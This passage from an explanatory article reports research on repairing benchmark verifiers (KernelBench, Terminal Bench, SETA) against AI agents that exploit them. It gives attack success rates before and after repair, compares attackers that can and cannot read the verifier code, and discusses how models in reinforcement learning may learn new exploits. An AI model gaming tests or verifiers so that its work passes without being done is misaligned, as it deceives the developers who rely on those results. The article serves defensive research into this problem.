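KernelBench was a favourable case because all its tasks share a verifier, so one fix protects them all. Even there, the repaired verifier at first rejected every honest attempt in the test. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which didn't use the standard way of submitting custom code. Nothing therefore stopped the fixer from blocking that method along with the exploits. The researchers later had the fixer relax two of its defences, and then 98 per cent of Gemini's honest attempts passed while all the attacks still failed. But when they relaxed the fifth-round verifier in the same way, the success rate of Gemini's own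 exploits rose from zero to 61 per cent.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first moved the verifier to a separate environment that the agent could not alter. They then ran a similar loop, in which each repaired verifier had to accept a collection of known honest solutions as well as a new one. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and three stronger models attacked them. Only some attackers could read the verifier's code.

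| Attacker | Success without the code | Success with the code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

The weaker model's fixes held up against stronger models and blocked very little honest work. Without the checks for honest solutions, though, only 71 per cent of Opus 5's honest attempts passed. On SETA, a larger set of automatically generated tasks, the fixes blocked more honest work for one model, Gemini, whose pass rate on honest attempts fell from 92.5 to 84.5 per cent.

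After the repairs, attackers that could read the verifier's code still succeeded often. On KernelBench, Opus 5 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts when it could read the code and in none when it couldn't. Zhong and colleagues' result of zero therefore applies to attackers that can't see how the verifier works, but many coding agents can read the tests they have to pass.

### Which side gains ground

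Repair also slowed. When Opus 5 could read the code, its success rate on Terminal Bench fell from 96 to 77 per cent in the first two rounds, but only from 67 to 63 per cent in the last five. One likely reason is that the loop finds the easiest flaws first. Suppose each round has a 10 per cent chance of finding one flaw and a 1 per cent chance of finding another. After 20 rounds, the first flaw has a 12 per cent chance of surviving and the second an 82 per cent chance. A stronger attacker may find the second flaw easily. The attacker also needs only one surviving flaw, and if a verifier starts with ten flaws of the easier kind, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one survives the same 20 rounds.

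Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can search first and give their own hacker more information than the eventual attacker will have. Zeng and colleagues repaired verifiers using a hacker that either could or could not read the verifier's code. When Opus 5 later attacked with access to the code, it succeeded 63 per cent of the time if the hacker had been able to read the code and 91 per cent if it had not. Fixes also accumulate, because each one becomes part of the verifier that the next round attacks. In the same study, 15 rounds of repair protected the tasks better than collecting a batch of attacks and fixing all the flaws they exposed at once.

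Other kinds of repair also fix only errors that someone has found or anticipated. Domain randomisation doesn't remove a bug that every simulator shares, and self-play misses positions that neither player seeks out. Planning models can pass every test while still containing most of the errors planted in them. Changing the verifier can't repair some benchmark tasks, because real and fake work leave the same visible result.

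The attackers in Zeng and colleagues' tests had only three attempts at each task and did not learn from their successes. A model in reinforcement learning can make far more attempts, and each success makes it more likely to use the same exploit again. KataGo's defences stopped known attacks but lost to attackers that had trained against them, and a repaired benchmark could fail in a similar way. Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing the repairs while a model trains, to fix new exploits as it learns them, but have not yet tested this.
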